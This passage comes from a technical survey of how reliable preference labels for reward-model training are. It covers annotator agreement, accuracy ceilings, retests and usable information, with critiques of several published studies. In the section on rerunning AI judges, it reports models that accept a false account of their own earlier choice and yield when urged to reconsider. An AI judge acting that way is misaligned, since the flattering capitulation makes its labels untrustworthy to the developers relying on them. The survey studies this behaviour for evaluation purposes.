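The pairs part reflects preferences the pool shares. The annotators part arises when some people choose response 1 more often than others. The pairs × annotators interaction reflects individual taste, where a person differs from the pool on particular pairs, and the residual is noise.

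| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators | Pairs × annotators | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| C | 64% | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This separates B from D, which have the same kappa. The interaction and the residual are hard to tell apart if each annotator judges each pair only once. Large groups with shared tastes, as in D, still show up in a table of agreement between annotators, but one person's taste looks the same as noise unless that person judges the same pair more than once.

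The theory can also show which extra data would help. Suppose that annotators rate the outputs of several AI systems, and the aim is to rank the systems. The reliability of the ranking, called the generalizability coefficient, is

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sr / n_r + σ²_sp / n_p + σ²_spr / (n_p n_r))

Here s, r and p stand for systems, raters and prompts, n is the number of each, and σ²_s is the variance of the systems' true averages. The term σ²_sr measures how much raters differ over which systems are better. Its contribution to the error shrinks only with more raters, however many prompts are added.

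Sadab and Sakhawat applied this to their own benchmark, in which three annotators each rated emojis from eight systems for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The conventional analysis divides the variation between systems by the residual variation, which gave a ratio of 18.62 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. That test is sound if only these three people's opinions matter. If they stand for Bangla speakers in general, the right divisor is the interaction between systems and raters. The ratio is then 11.85 / 20.25 = 0.59, with a p-value of 0.76, so the difference between systems is no longer significant. The number of significant pairwise differences between systems also fell, from 19 of 28 to none.

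Removing one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on who was left out. Length explained much of the original ranking. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while the other two gave little or no extra credit for length. A ranking based only on comparisons between outputs with equal numbers of emojis had almost no relation to the original.

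With three annotators, the stricter test has little power, so the systems may still differ in quality even though the data can't rank them. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a G of 0.8 would take 27 annotators, but that number looks too low. Their calculation seems to treat the observed spread between the systems' averages as real, although the annotators' differences in taste would produce a spread at least that large on their own.

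The same limit applies to preference datasets. If three contractors label 40,000 pairs, the developer gets a precise record of what those three people like. A model trained on it may predict their future labels well and still predict other people's labels poorly.

### From agreement to accuracy and bits

Agreement between annotators also limits how well any model can predict a single label. The derivation of this limit assumes that both labels are equally common, that annotators are drawn at random from one pool and judge independently, and that the predictor does not know which annotator gave the label.

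Take one pair, and let q be the share of the pool that would choose the more popular response. The margin, m = 2q − 1, is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees. Two random annotators give the same label with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = (1 + m²) / 2

The best possible predictor always picks the more popular response, so it matches a random annotator with probability q = (1 + m) / 2. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) states the same limit as a minimum error of 1 − q.

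Now average over all pairs. If agreement is a, the average of m² must be 2a − 1, which is kappa. The best accuracy depends on the average of m, and agreement alone does not determine that. But m lies between 0 and 1, so its average is at least the average of m², which is κ. It is also at most √κ, since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Therefore

a ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

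A similar argument works for information. Before seeing the pair, a predictor faces 1 bit of uncertainty about a balanced label. Knowing q reduces this to H(q), a gain of 1 − H(q) bits. This gain is a convex function of m², so for a given kappa its average is smallest when every pair has the same margin. It is largest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. Hence

1 − H((1 + √κ) / 2) ≤ bits per label ≤ κ

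With 63 percent agreement, kappa is 0.26 and its square root is 0.51. The best achievable accuracy is between 63 and 75.5 percent, and the available information is between 0.20 and 0.26 bits per label.

| Agreement | Kappa | Best accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60–72.4% | 0.15–0.20 |
| 63% | 0.26 | 63–75.5% | 0.20–0.26 |
| 68% (dataset A) | 0.36 | 68–80% | 0.28–0.36 |
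| 72.6% (InstructGPT's training labelers) | 0.45 | 72.6–83.6% | 0.36–0.45 |
| 75.2% | 0.50 | 75.2–85.5% | 0.40–0.50 |
| 82% (dataset C) | 0.64 | 82–90% | 0.53–0.64 |

For a given agreement rate, the pattern of votes that allows the highest accuracy gives the least information. Suppose agreement is 63 percent. If annotators are unanimous on 26 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best accuracy is 0.26 + 0.74 / 2 = 63 percent, and the best predictor gains 0.26 bits because it can predict the unanimous labels with certainty. If every pair instead splits 75.5 to 24.5, the best accuracy rises to 75.5 percent, but no label is certain and the gain falls to 0.20 bits. Dataset A is of this second kind, with every pair split in the same proportion, so its best accuracy of 80 percent is at the top of its range.

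If any of these assumptions fails, the estimated ceiling can be wrong. The researchers and crowdworkers behind Anthropic's 63 percent may not form one pool, so the row for that figure is only a rough guide to the dataset. Annotators who confer agree more often, which makes the ceiling look too high. For dataset D, the formulas give 50 percent and 0 bits, which is correct only for a predictor without access to the annotator's identity.

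### Whether a model can exceed human agreement

People often say that a model cannot agree with human labels more than humans agree with each other. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made this its main hypothesis after comparing a classifier with human annotators on tweets in 13 languages. For Albanian and Spanish, the classifier scored barely above chance and very close to the annotators' agreement, which looks like a ceiling.

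The derivation shows that agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can take. In dataset A, two annotators agree on 68 percent of pairs, but a model that always picks the better response matches 80 percent of the labels. The model's figure is higher because only one annotator's slips reduce it, while the slips of both annotators reduce their agreement. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used a large set of simulations to argue against the common claim that agreement is the ceiling. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), models in that work reached an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 67 percent where humans reached 57.

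*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences between pieces of AI-generated music. When three annotators relabeled the 500 test pairs for musicality, they matched the original labels 75.2 percent of the time. The paper's best reward model matched them 78.2 percent of the time. This is quite possible, because 75.2 percent agreement puts the ceiling somewhere between 75.2 and 85.5 percent. Under the common claim that human agreement is itself the ceiling, the model's score would suggest a leak of test data or some other error. With 500 pairs, the score also has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the model may not exceed human agreement at all.

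Ma and colleagues considered whether the score was too good and concluded it was not. They also describe a "significant capability gap" because leading general-purpose models struggle to pass 80 percent. With labels this noisy, even a perfect model could score below 80 percent, so some of that gap may be impossible to close.

Published ceilings can also be too high. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers judged each pair of AI-generated graphics. The intended ceiling for models was one designer's accuracy at predicting the majority vote of the other four. But the formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts each designer's own vote toward the majority that the designer is supposed to predict.

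The error matters most for pairs that split three to two. For each of the three designers in the majority, the other four split 2–2, which counts as half a success. For each of the two in the minority, the other four split 3–1 against, which counts as a failure. The average success rate is therefore 0.3, but the published formula gives 0.6.

| Votes | Share of pairs | Own vote counted | Own vote left out |
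|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| Average if all five flipped coins | | 0.688 | 0.500 |

The problem is clearest in the last row, where the published formula would make designers who chose by coin flip appear to predict each other 68.8 percent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues describe their model's score of 0.611 as 13 points below the level of a single designer, but with each designer's own vote left out, the model is about as good as one. Higher scores are possible, because a model that knew what designers prefer on average could beat any individual designer. On the pairs where all five designers agreed, the model was right only 65.3 percent of the time. Few of those agreements can be accidental, since the designers were unanimous on 17 percent of pairs and coin flips would produce unanimity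 on about 6 percent, so there should be plenty left to learn.

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic speech, has a similar problem. It defines the human ceiling as the share of listeners who side with the majority, counting only pairs with a clear majority. On one older dataset, this ceiling is 0.887, and an automatic metric scores 0.909 on a wider set of pairs. On recordings from four commercial systems, the ceiling is 0.764 and the best metric scores 0.528, which looks like a large gap.

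But the researchers also split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into random halves, and the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53 percent of the time, so the listeners had almost no shared preference to predict. Selecting pairs with a clear majority can produce a high ceiling even when listeners share no preference. If fifteen people choose by flipping coins and one keeps only the pairs where at least eleven choices match, the average share in the majority is 0.76.

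This error is more likely with fewer votes per pair. Among three coin flips, the larger side holds 75 percent of the votes on average, so a ceiling calculated from the larger side would be 75 percent for pure noise. Statistical corrections exist, but Inoshita found that they disagree widely. On a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 annotators per item, the estimated share of a classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38 percent to more than 100 percent, depending on the method. Measuring agreement between different annotators avoids the problem because it never compares a vote with itself. It yields a range rather than a single number, which reflects the limits of what a few votes can show.

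Agreement figures from other studies can also be misleading. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) trained models to recognize abnormal brain recordings and found that the usual level of agreement between specialists did not limit the models' performance on one well-known dataset. A single team had labeled that dataset, and a model can learn one team's habits. Likewise, when a single AI judge provides all the preference labels, that judge's consistency sets the ceiling, even if other judges would disagree with its labels.

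A model's agreement with the labels can also differ from its accuracy. In dataset A, a model that always identifies the better response matches only 80 percent of single labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. This bound can hold if the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. In dataset C the mistakes are related, and a model that always picks the longer response matches 90 percent of the labels but chooses the better response only half the time.

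### Two reliable panels that disagree

Dataset C is invented, but something like it happened with SummEval, a widely used collection of text summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the two panels with each other and with an AI judge.

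Both panels were reliable. For coherence, a single crowdworker's ratings had a reliability of 0.49, while the average of all five had a reliability of 0.83 and the experts' average 0.79. A perfect predictor's correlation with an average rating equals the square root of that average's reliability, so a model could in principle reach a correlation of 0.91 with the crowdworkers' average and 0.89 with the experts'.

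The AI judge's actual correlations, averaged over the four qualities, were 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' own ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, which suggests that a weak judge isn't the reason for the 0.04. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the judge model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but their agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

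Random error can hide a real relationship between two panels. Classical test theory corrects for this by dividing the panels' correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For coherence, the panels' averages correlate at 0.04, and the corrected correlation is 0.04 / √(0.79 × 0.83), or about 0.05. Even without random error, the averages would have been almost uncorrelated.

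Between 18 and 34 percent of the variance in the experts' average ratings was associated with which system had written the summary. For the crowdworkers, the figure was about 1 percent, no more than chance would produce, while 11 to 16 percent was associated with the article being summarized. The crowdworkers may have been responding more to the articles than to the quality of the summaries. Summary length does not explain their ratings, since the correlation between the two was less than 0.1.

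The comparison doesn't show why the panels differed or that the experts were right. Both groups received the same instructions, but the experts rated the summaries twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, which probably raised their reliability. Still, a developer who had hired only the crowdworkers would have measured a reliability above 0.8 and had no reason to suspect that experts would give unrelated ratings. Detecting such a disagreement requires a second group of annotators to judge some of the same items, and few datasets include one.

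## Asking the same annotator twice

When two annotators disagree about a pair, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have answered carelessly. A developer can start to tell these apart by showing the same pair to the same person again. Someone with a settled taste will usually repeat the choice, while someone who guessed will repeat it about half the time. The share of pairs that get the same label both times is called test-retest agreement.

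Few projects measure how well annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of language-processing research, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported it. Many of the other papers had no reason to measure it, but human labels are common enough in the field that 56 is still very few.

### Designing the repeat

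Repeating a random sample of each annotator's pairs gives a self-agreement rate that holds for the whole dataset, while repeating a sample of disputed pairs gives a lower rate. If a second annotator also judges the repeated pairs, the developer can compare self-agreement with agreement between annotators on the same pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, for $5,000 in total. Repeating 5 percent of the items adds 500 labels and $250. If annotators agree with themselves around 68 percent of the time, 500 repeats are enough to measure that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

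They also say 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one annotator, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, and roughly one in 17 annotators answering at random would match their own earlier answers at least 14 times.

The wait between the two judgments involves a compromise. If it is short, annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose they do this on a share m of pairs and judge the rest afresh, with a true agreement of r. The observed agreement is then

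m + (1 − m) × r

If m is 0.3, dataset B's coin flips produce an agreement of 0.65 instead of 0.50, which looks almost as good as dataset A's.

A long wait makes annotators less likely to remember their first answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds. If 10 percent of preferences reverse between the sessions, the perfectly consistent annotators of dataset D score 0.90 on self-agreement, even though every label was sincere. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that compared waiting times, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, self-agreement fell as the wait grew. Fading memory and changing opinions would each explain the drop. If many annotators switch in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common, such as revised instructions or an event in the news.

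The developer should hide the annotator's first answer and mix repeated pairs with new ones without labeling them, because annotators who recognize a repeat may try to appear consistent.

Changing one thing about the repeated pair makes it possible to test for a particular fault:

| Repeat | What low agreement suggests | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same order | Guessing, slips or an unsettled preference | Memory raises it, a change of mind lowers it |
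| Same pair, responses swapped | The same, plus a habit of choosing by position | Ordinary noise, unless the developer also runs same-order repeats |
| Same responses, prompt or question reworded | The same, plus sensitivity to wording | The new wording may change the meaning |

An annotator might have firm preferences on 80 percent of pairs and pick the first response on the rest. If the pairs are repeated in the same order, this annotator makes the same choice every time. If the responses are swapped, the annotator chooses the same response in only 80 percent of pairs, and the 20-point difference is the effect of position. The overall share of wins for the first response can hide this effect, because annotators who favor the first position may cancel out others who favor the second.

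Rewording the question takes more care. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but they reject changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete", which adds a second criterion.

### Retest agreement in the five invented datasets

In datasets A to C, annotators match their own earlier labels exactly as often as they match each other's, because any randomness in their labels is independent each time. In D and E, annotators always repeat their earlier answers.

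| Dataset | Two annotators | Same annotator twice |
|---|---|---|
| A, better response 80 percent of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| B, coin flips | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C, longer response 90 percent of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| D, two groups with opposite preferences | 0.50 | 1 |
| E, a property the small model cannot read | 1 | 1 |

B and D are identical in the first column and as far apart as possible in the second. C again does better than A. An annotator who prefers the longer response today will choose it again next week, even if someone swaps the order of the responses or rewords the prompt. No kind of repeat can reveal the problem with C, because its annotators consistently apply the wrong criterion.

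A retest also provides the missing number needed to split label variance into shared preference, individual taste and noise. When the two labels are equally common, 2 × (test-retest agreement) − 1 is the share of variance that is stable, and the rest is noise. Kappa between annotators is the share due to shared preference. Subtracting kappa from the stable share gives the share due to individual taste.

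The formulas for the ceiling also work with test-retest agreement in place of agreement between annotators. They then give the limit for a predictor that knows who labeled each pair. This estimate of the limit is too high when annotators remember their first answers.

If nothing changes between sessions, annotators from one pool should on average agree with themselves at least as much as they agree with each other, because differences in taste lower only the agreement between annotators. If self-agreement is lower, either the sample is too small or something changed between sessions.

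### Retests of real annotators

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, describes one of the few retests on preference pairs. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again, with their first choices hidden.

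| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This retest is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable, though it makes sense that they would be. The gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 22. The rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 75 percent, which includes the rate expected from guessing. The research team nevertheless relied on this result when it dropped the slight preferences and built its reward model on the 291 clearest pairs. Even the strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time, although people were judging answers to their own questions and no one else could know their preferences better.

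Abercrombie and colleagues ran a larger retest on other kinds of labels. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 texts for each of four tasks and relabeled them two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement between annotators | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
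| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People disagreed with each other 33.3 percent of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.8 percent of the time, so about three quarters of the disagreement would have remained even if everyone had had the same tastes. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary material. The least consistent person repeated 67.5 percent of their labels and the most consistent 81.5 percent, so removing a few careless workers would not have eliminated the inconsistency.

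The researchers hoped that the two measures together would also classify single items. An item on which people agree with themselves but not with each other would be subjective, and one on which they do neither would be ambiguous or hard. Two experts read the items and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories had no significant relation to the measurements. The experts also had trouble agreeing, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, so the problem may lie as much with their categories as with the method. For now, it is safer to compare the two measures over a whole dataset than on individual pairs.

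### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental retests in two datasets collected by others. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Both use scores out of 100 instead of choices between two responses. PRISM has some exact repeats and PluriHarms has none, so the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was the case for 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

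These figures are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the prompts in the 136 inconsistent pairs were nearly all identical, but only 65 of the pairs also had identical responses. In the other 71, annotators gave different scores to different responses, which is not a contradiction. The paper's appendix also reports a much higher rate for PRISM at the same level of similarity, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs, and does not explain the difference. PRISM shows people several responses to one prompt, so the larger set probably consists mostly of different responses to the same prompt.

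The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In one of these pairs, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its students. By the classification in the appendix, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher about 106 times. These sensible answers make up about 44 percent of the 240 "inconsistencies".

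The three remaining pairs of prompts, which make the same request in different words, are better evidence. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent. Two versions of a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. Because the average moved, the change in wording must have shifted many people's scores in the same direction, and hiring more annotators would not remove that effect. On a question about reverse-engineering an app, 22 percent of annotators changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the changes canceled out and the two averages were almost equal. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common.

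The 15-point threshold is also debatable. The researchers chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, about 32 percent of them exceed one standard deviation, however small it is, so a threshold set this way will flag many pairs as inconsistent even when annotators are careful. The researchers also tried a threshold of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each annotator, on a wider set of pairs. It flagged 21 percent of pairs in PRISM and 15 percent in PluriHarms, compared with the 5 percent that a bell curve would give. Large jumps are therefore unusually common, though the wider set also contains prompts that are less alike.

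A change in an annotator's scores doesn't always change which response they prefer. If someone scores one response 90 on Monday and 70 on Friday, and scores the other 40 both times, the label stays the same. If the scores are 62 and 60, a three-point change can reverse the label. The paper's guidelines say that for choices between two responses, the threshold should be any change that would flip the choice.

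### The 44 identical cases

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference to report | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: made up on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
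| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers acknowledge that these examples do not show how common such cases are, because the search began with pairs that were already inconsistent. They also did not require the earlier conversation to match, and a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" may deserve a different score depending on what the advice was.

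The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But this result follows largely from their definition, because they decided whether a case was a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.

### Whether inconsistent annotators lean one way

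The paper's most important claim for training is that inconsistency biases the labels in one direction. To test this, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied.

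Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above the median. Removing one half of the annotators would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that results from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five, and they report in the abstract that filtering flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the appendix, they list 17 verdicts that changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted and 11 that changed when only the less consistent half did. The sum of these counts would match the 18.6 percent if there are about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the less consistent half flips about 11 percent of verdicts.

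Their ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an attentive annotator should give them different scores. An annotator who scores every prompt on a grave subject close to 100 will have a low ratio and a high average, and this alone would produce some of the reported link. Retesting annotators on the same prompts would avoid this problem.

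Ghafouri and colleagues reply to several objections, including that the inconsistencies could come from inattention. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. This is only partly convincing, because people can pass a few obvious checks and still lose concentration elsewhere, as one would expect them to on a routine greeting.

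They give two replies to the objection that statistical models with a separate error rate for each annotator could absorb the noise. The first, that an absent preference and an unstable one need different treatment, is sound. The second, that the errors lean in one direction, rests on the doubtful ratio. They agree with critics that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering would produce better reward models.

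In the study, age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for consistency when hiring and has to measure it.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators with a different method, borrowed from psychology. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After some choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to explain their choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

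In 91 percent of these 200 swaps, annotators raised no objection in their written reasons. One annotator had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Because some people noticed swaps without objecting, the 91 percent of swaps that drew no objection probably overstates how many they missed.

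Missing a swap is different from choosing differently on a retest. Wu's participants saw one response and a statement about what they had done, which they could accept out of trust or forgetfulness, and they never compared the two responses again. Someone with firm preferences might accept every swap and still make the same 20 choices a week later, while someone who chose by coin flip might remember the outcome and object every time. The swaps also didn't change the labels, since participants had already made their real choices. Wu later trains reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the 91 percent does not estimate how many labels in real datasets are wrong.

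The experiment casts doubt on written justifications as a quality check. Some projects, including HelpSteer3-Preference, ask annotators to explain their choices. Wu found that annotators wrote reasons for swapped responses that were as long as those for their actual choices, and spent as long writing them, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the annotator held the preference beforehand.

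### Moods and working conditions

A retest treats changes in an annotator's labels between two occasions as random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that some changes may not be random. Annotators who are tired or distressed, perhaps after hours of reading about violence or self-harm, might prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. If a share f of labels come from people in such a state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, a comforting response that would have won 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent.

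Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure this shift more precisely without reducing it. Labels collected under shared conditions also carry less information than the same number of independent labels. For clusters of n annotators whose answers correlate at ρ, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

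These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence of the effect in preference labeling. They rely on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, whose work is related but often more disturbing. The hypothesis is plausible, and a developer could test it by having annotators relabel some pairs after distressing material and others after neutral material.

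The direction of the changes matters more here than their number. Suppose 100 choices change after the distressing material. If the changes are random, about 50 should go toward the more comforting response, and 65 would be hard to explain by chance. If changes after neutral material don't favor the comforting response, the annotators' state is a likely cause. An ordinary retest could miss this effect because people under the same strain both times may give the same biased answer twice.

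### Running an AI judge again

Repeating a judgment with an AI judge costs little, and starting each run in a new conversation rules out memory of the first answer. If the first answer stays in view, the test is different. Wu asked fifteen models to choose a response, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model yielded in 91 percent of cases. Neither result shows whether a fresh run would produce the same label, because both concern how models respond within a conversation.

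Repeated runs often differ because language models normally pick each word partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on the same items with identical settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbots' conversations and may declare a tie, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 percent of items. Newer models have outperformed all three, so developers should measure the consistency of the judge they use.

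Turning off the random sampling makes a judge far more repeatable but no more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the options on a different task, detecting summaries that contradict their source:

| Judge | Accuracy of one run, average | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

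They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The gains from a majority vote are bigger and appear for all three models.

A judge that gives identical output every time has a test-retest agreement of 1, regardless of how good its labels are. If it always picks the first response, rerunning it won't reveal this bias, but swapping the order of the responses will, because every choice reverses. Swapping won't reveal a bias toward long answers or the judge's own writing, because the judge will choose the same response in either order.

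## Measuring how much a given model can extract

Agreement and retests don't involve a model, so they can't show whether one would learn anything from the labels. Dataset E scores perfectly on both, but a small model trained on it would learn nothing. A developer can test for this by training a model to predict the labels and measuring, in bits, how much seeing the prompt and responses improves its predictions. The result is the dataset's usable information for that kind of model.

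### Information that a model cannot use

Shannon's information theory assumes unlimited computing power, so it can overstate how much information a given model can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, a method whose encryption key is public. Unlimited computation could recover the text, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted version holds exactly as much information about any label as the original. But a language model that easily recognizes the original as a complaint would do little better than chance on the encrypted version.

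Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family of predictors, V. This might be everything a developer could get by fine-tuning one particular language model. Each predictor f takes an input x, or an empty input ∅, and gives a probability to every possible label y. The definitions are

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) over all f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all f in V

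I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-entropy, H_V(Y), is the best log loss the model family V can reach without the input. Conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is the best it can reach with the input. V-information, I_V(X → Y), is the first minus the second, or how much the input reduces the best log loss.

The family V must include predictors that ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. It is zero if the input and the label are unrelated. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon mutual information. For preference labels, that is the upper limit implied by agreement between annotators.

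In Shannon's theory, processing an input can never add information about a label, but it can increase usable information by doing work that the model could not do itself, such as decrypting the text. In dataset E, the developer could run the code and add "passed" or "failed" to each response, and a small model could then extract the full 1 bit per label. A dataset with a low score may therefore need better inputs instead of new labels, as long as the final reward model gets those inputs too.

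### The procedure

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-information by training two models. For preference pairs, the procedure works like this:

1. Put the two responses to each prompt in random order and record whether the first or the second won.
2. Set aside a random sample of prompts, with all their pairs, for testing.
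3. Fine-tune one copy of a model to predict the label from the prompt and both responses.
4. Fine-tune another copy to predict the label from an empty string, so that it learns only how often each label occurs.
5. Compute both models' log loss on the held-out pairs, and subtract the loss with the input from the loss without it.

The random order matters. If the chosen response always came first, both models would predict the label perfectly and the difference would be zero.

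When each label occurs half the time, the model without the input can only answer 50 percent, which costs 1 bit. The estimate is then

usable information = 1 − log loss in bits

and the developer can skip the second model. The shortcut is safe even if the balance is slightly off. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second response won somewhat more often than the first, the loss without the input would be 0.997 bits.

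A validation loss of 0.612 in natural logarithms is 0.612 / 0.693 = 0.883 bits, which leaves 0.117 bits of usable information. The same calculation also works for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, so any developer who has trained one already has an estimate.

### The score of a single pair

The same two models give a score for each held-out pair, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call pointwise V-information, or PVI:

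PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the model trained without the input, and g′ is the model trained with it. The average PVI over the held-out pairs estimates V-information. For balanced two-way labels, PVI is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability g′ gave the recorded label.

| Probability given to the recorded label | PVI |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.986 |
| 80% | 0.678 |
| 50% | 0 |
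| 20% | −1.322 |
| 1% | −5.644 |

A pair can add at most 1 bit to the total but can subtract much more. With balanced two-way labels, a negative PVI means the model favored the rejected response.

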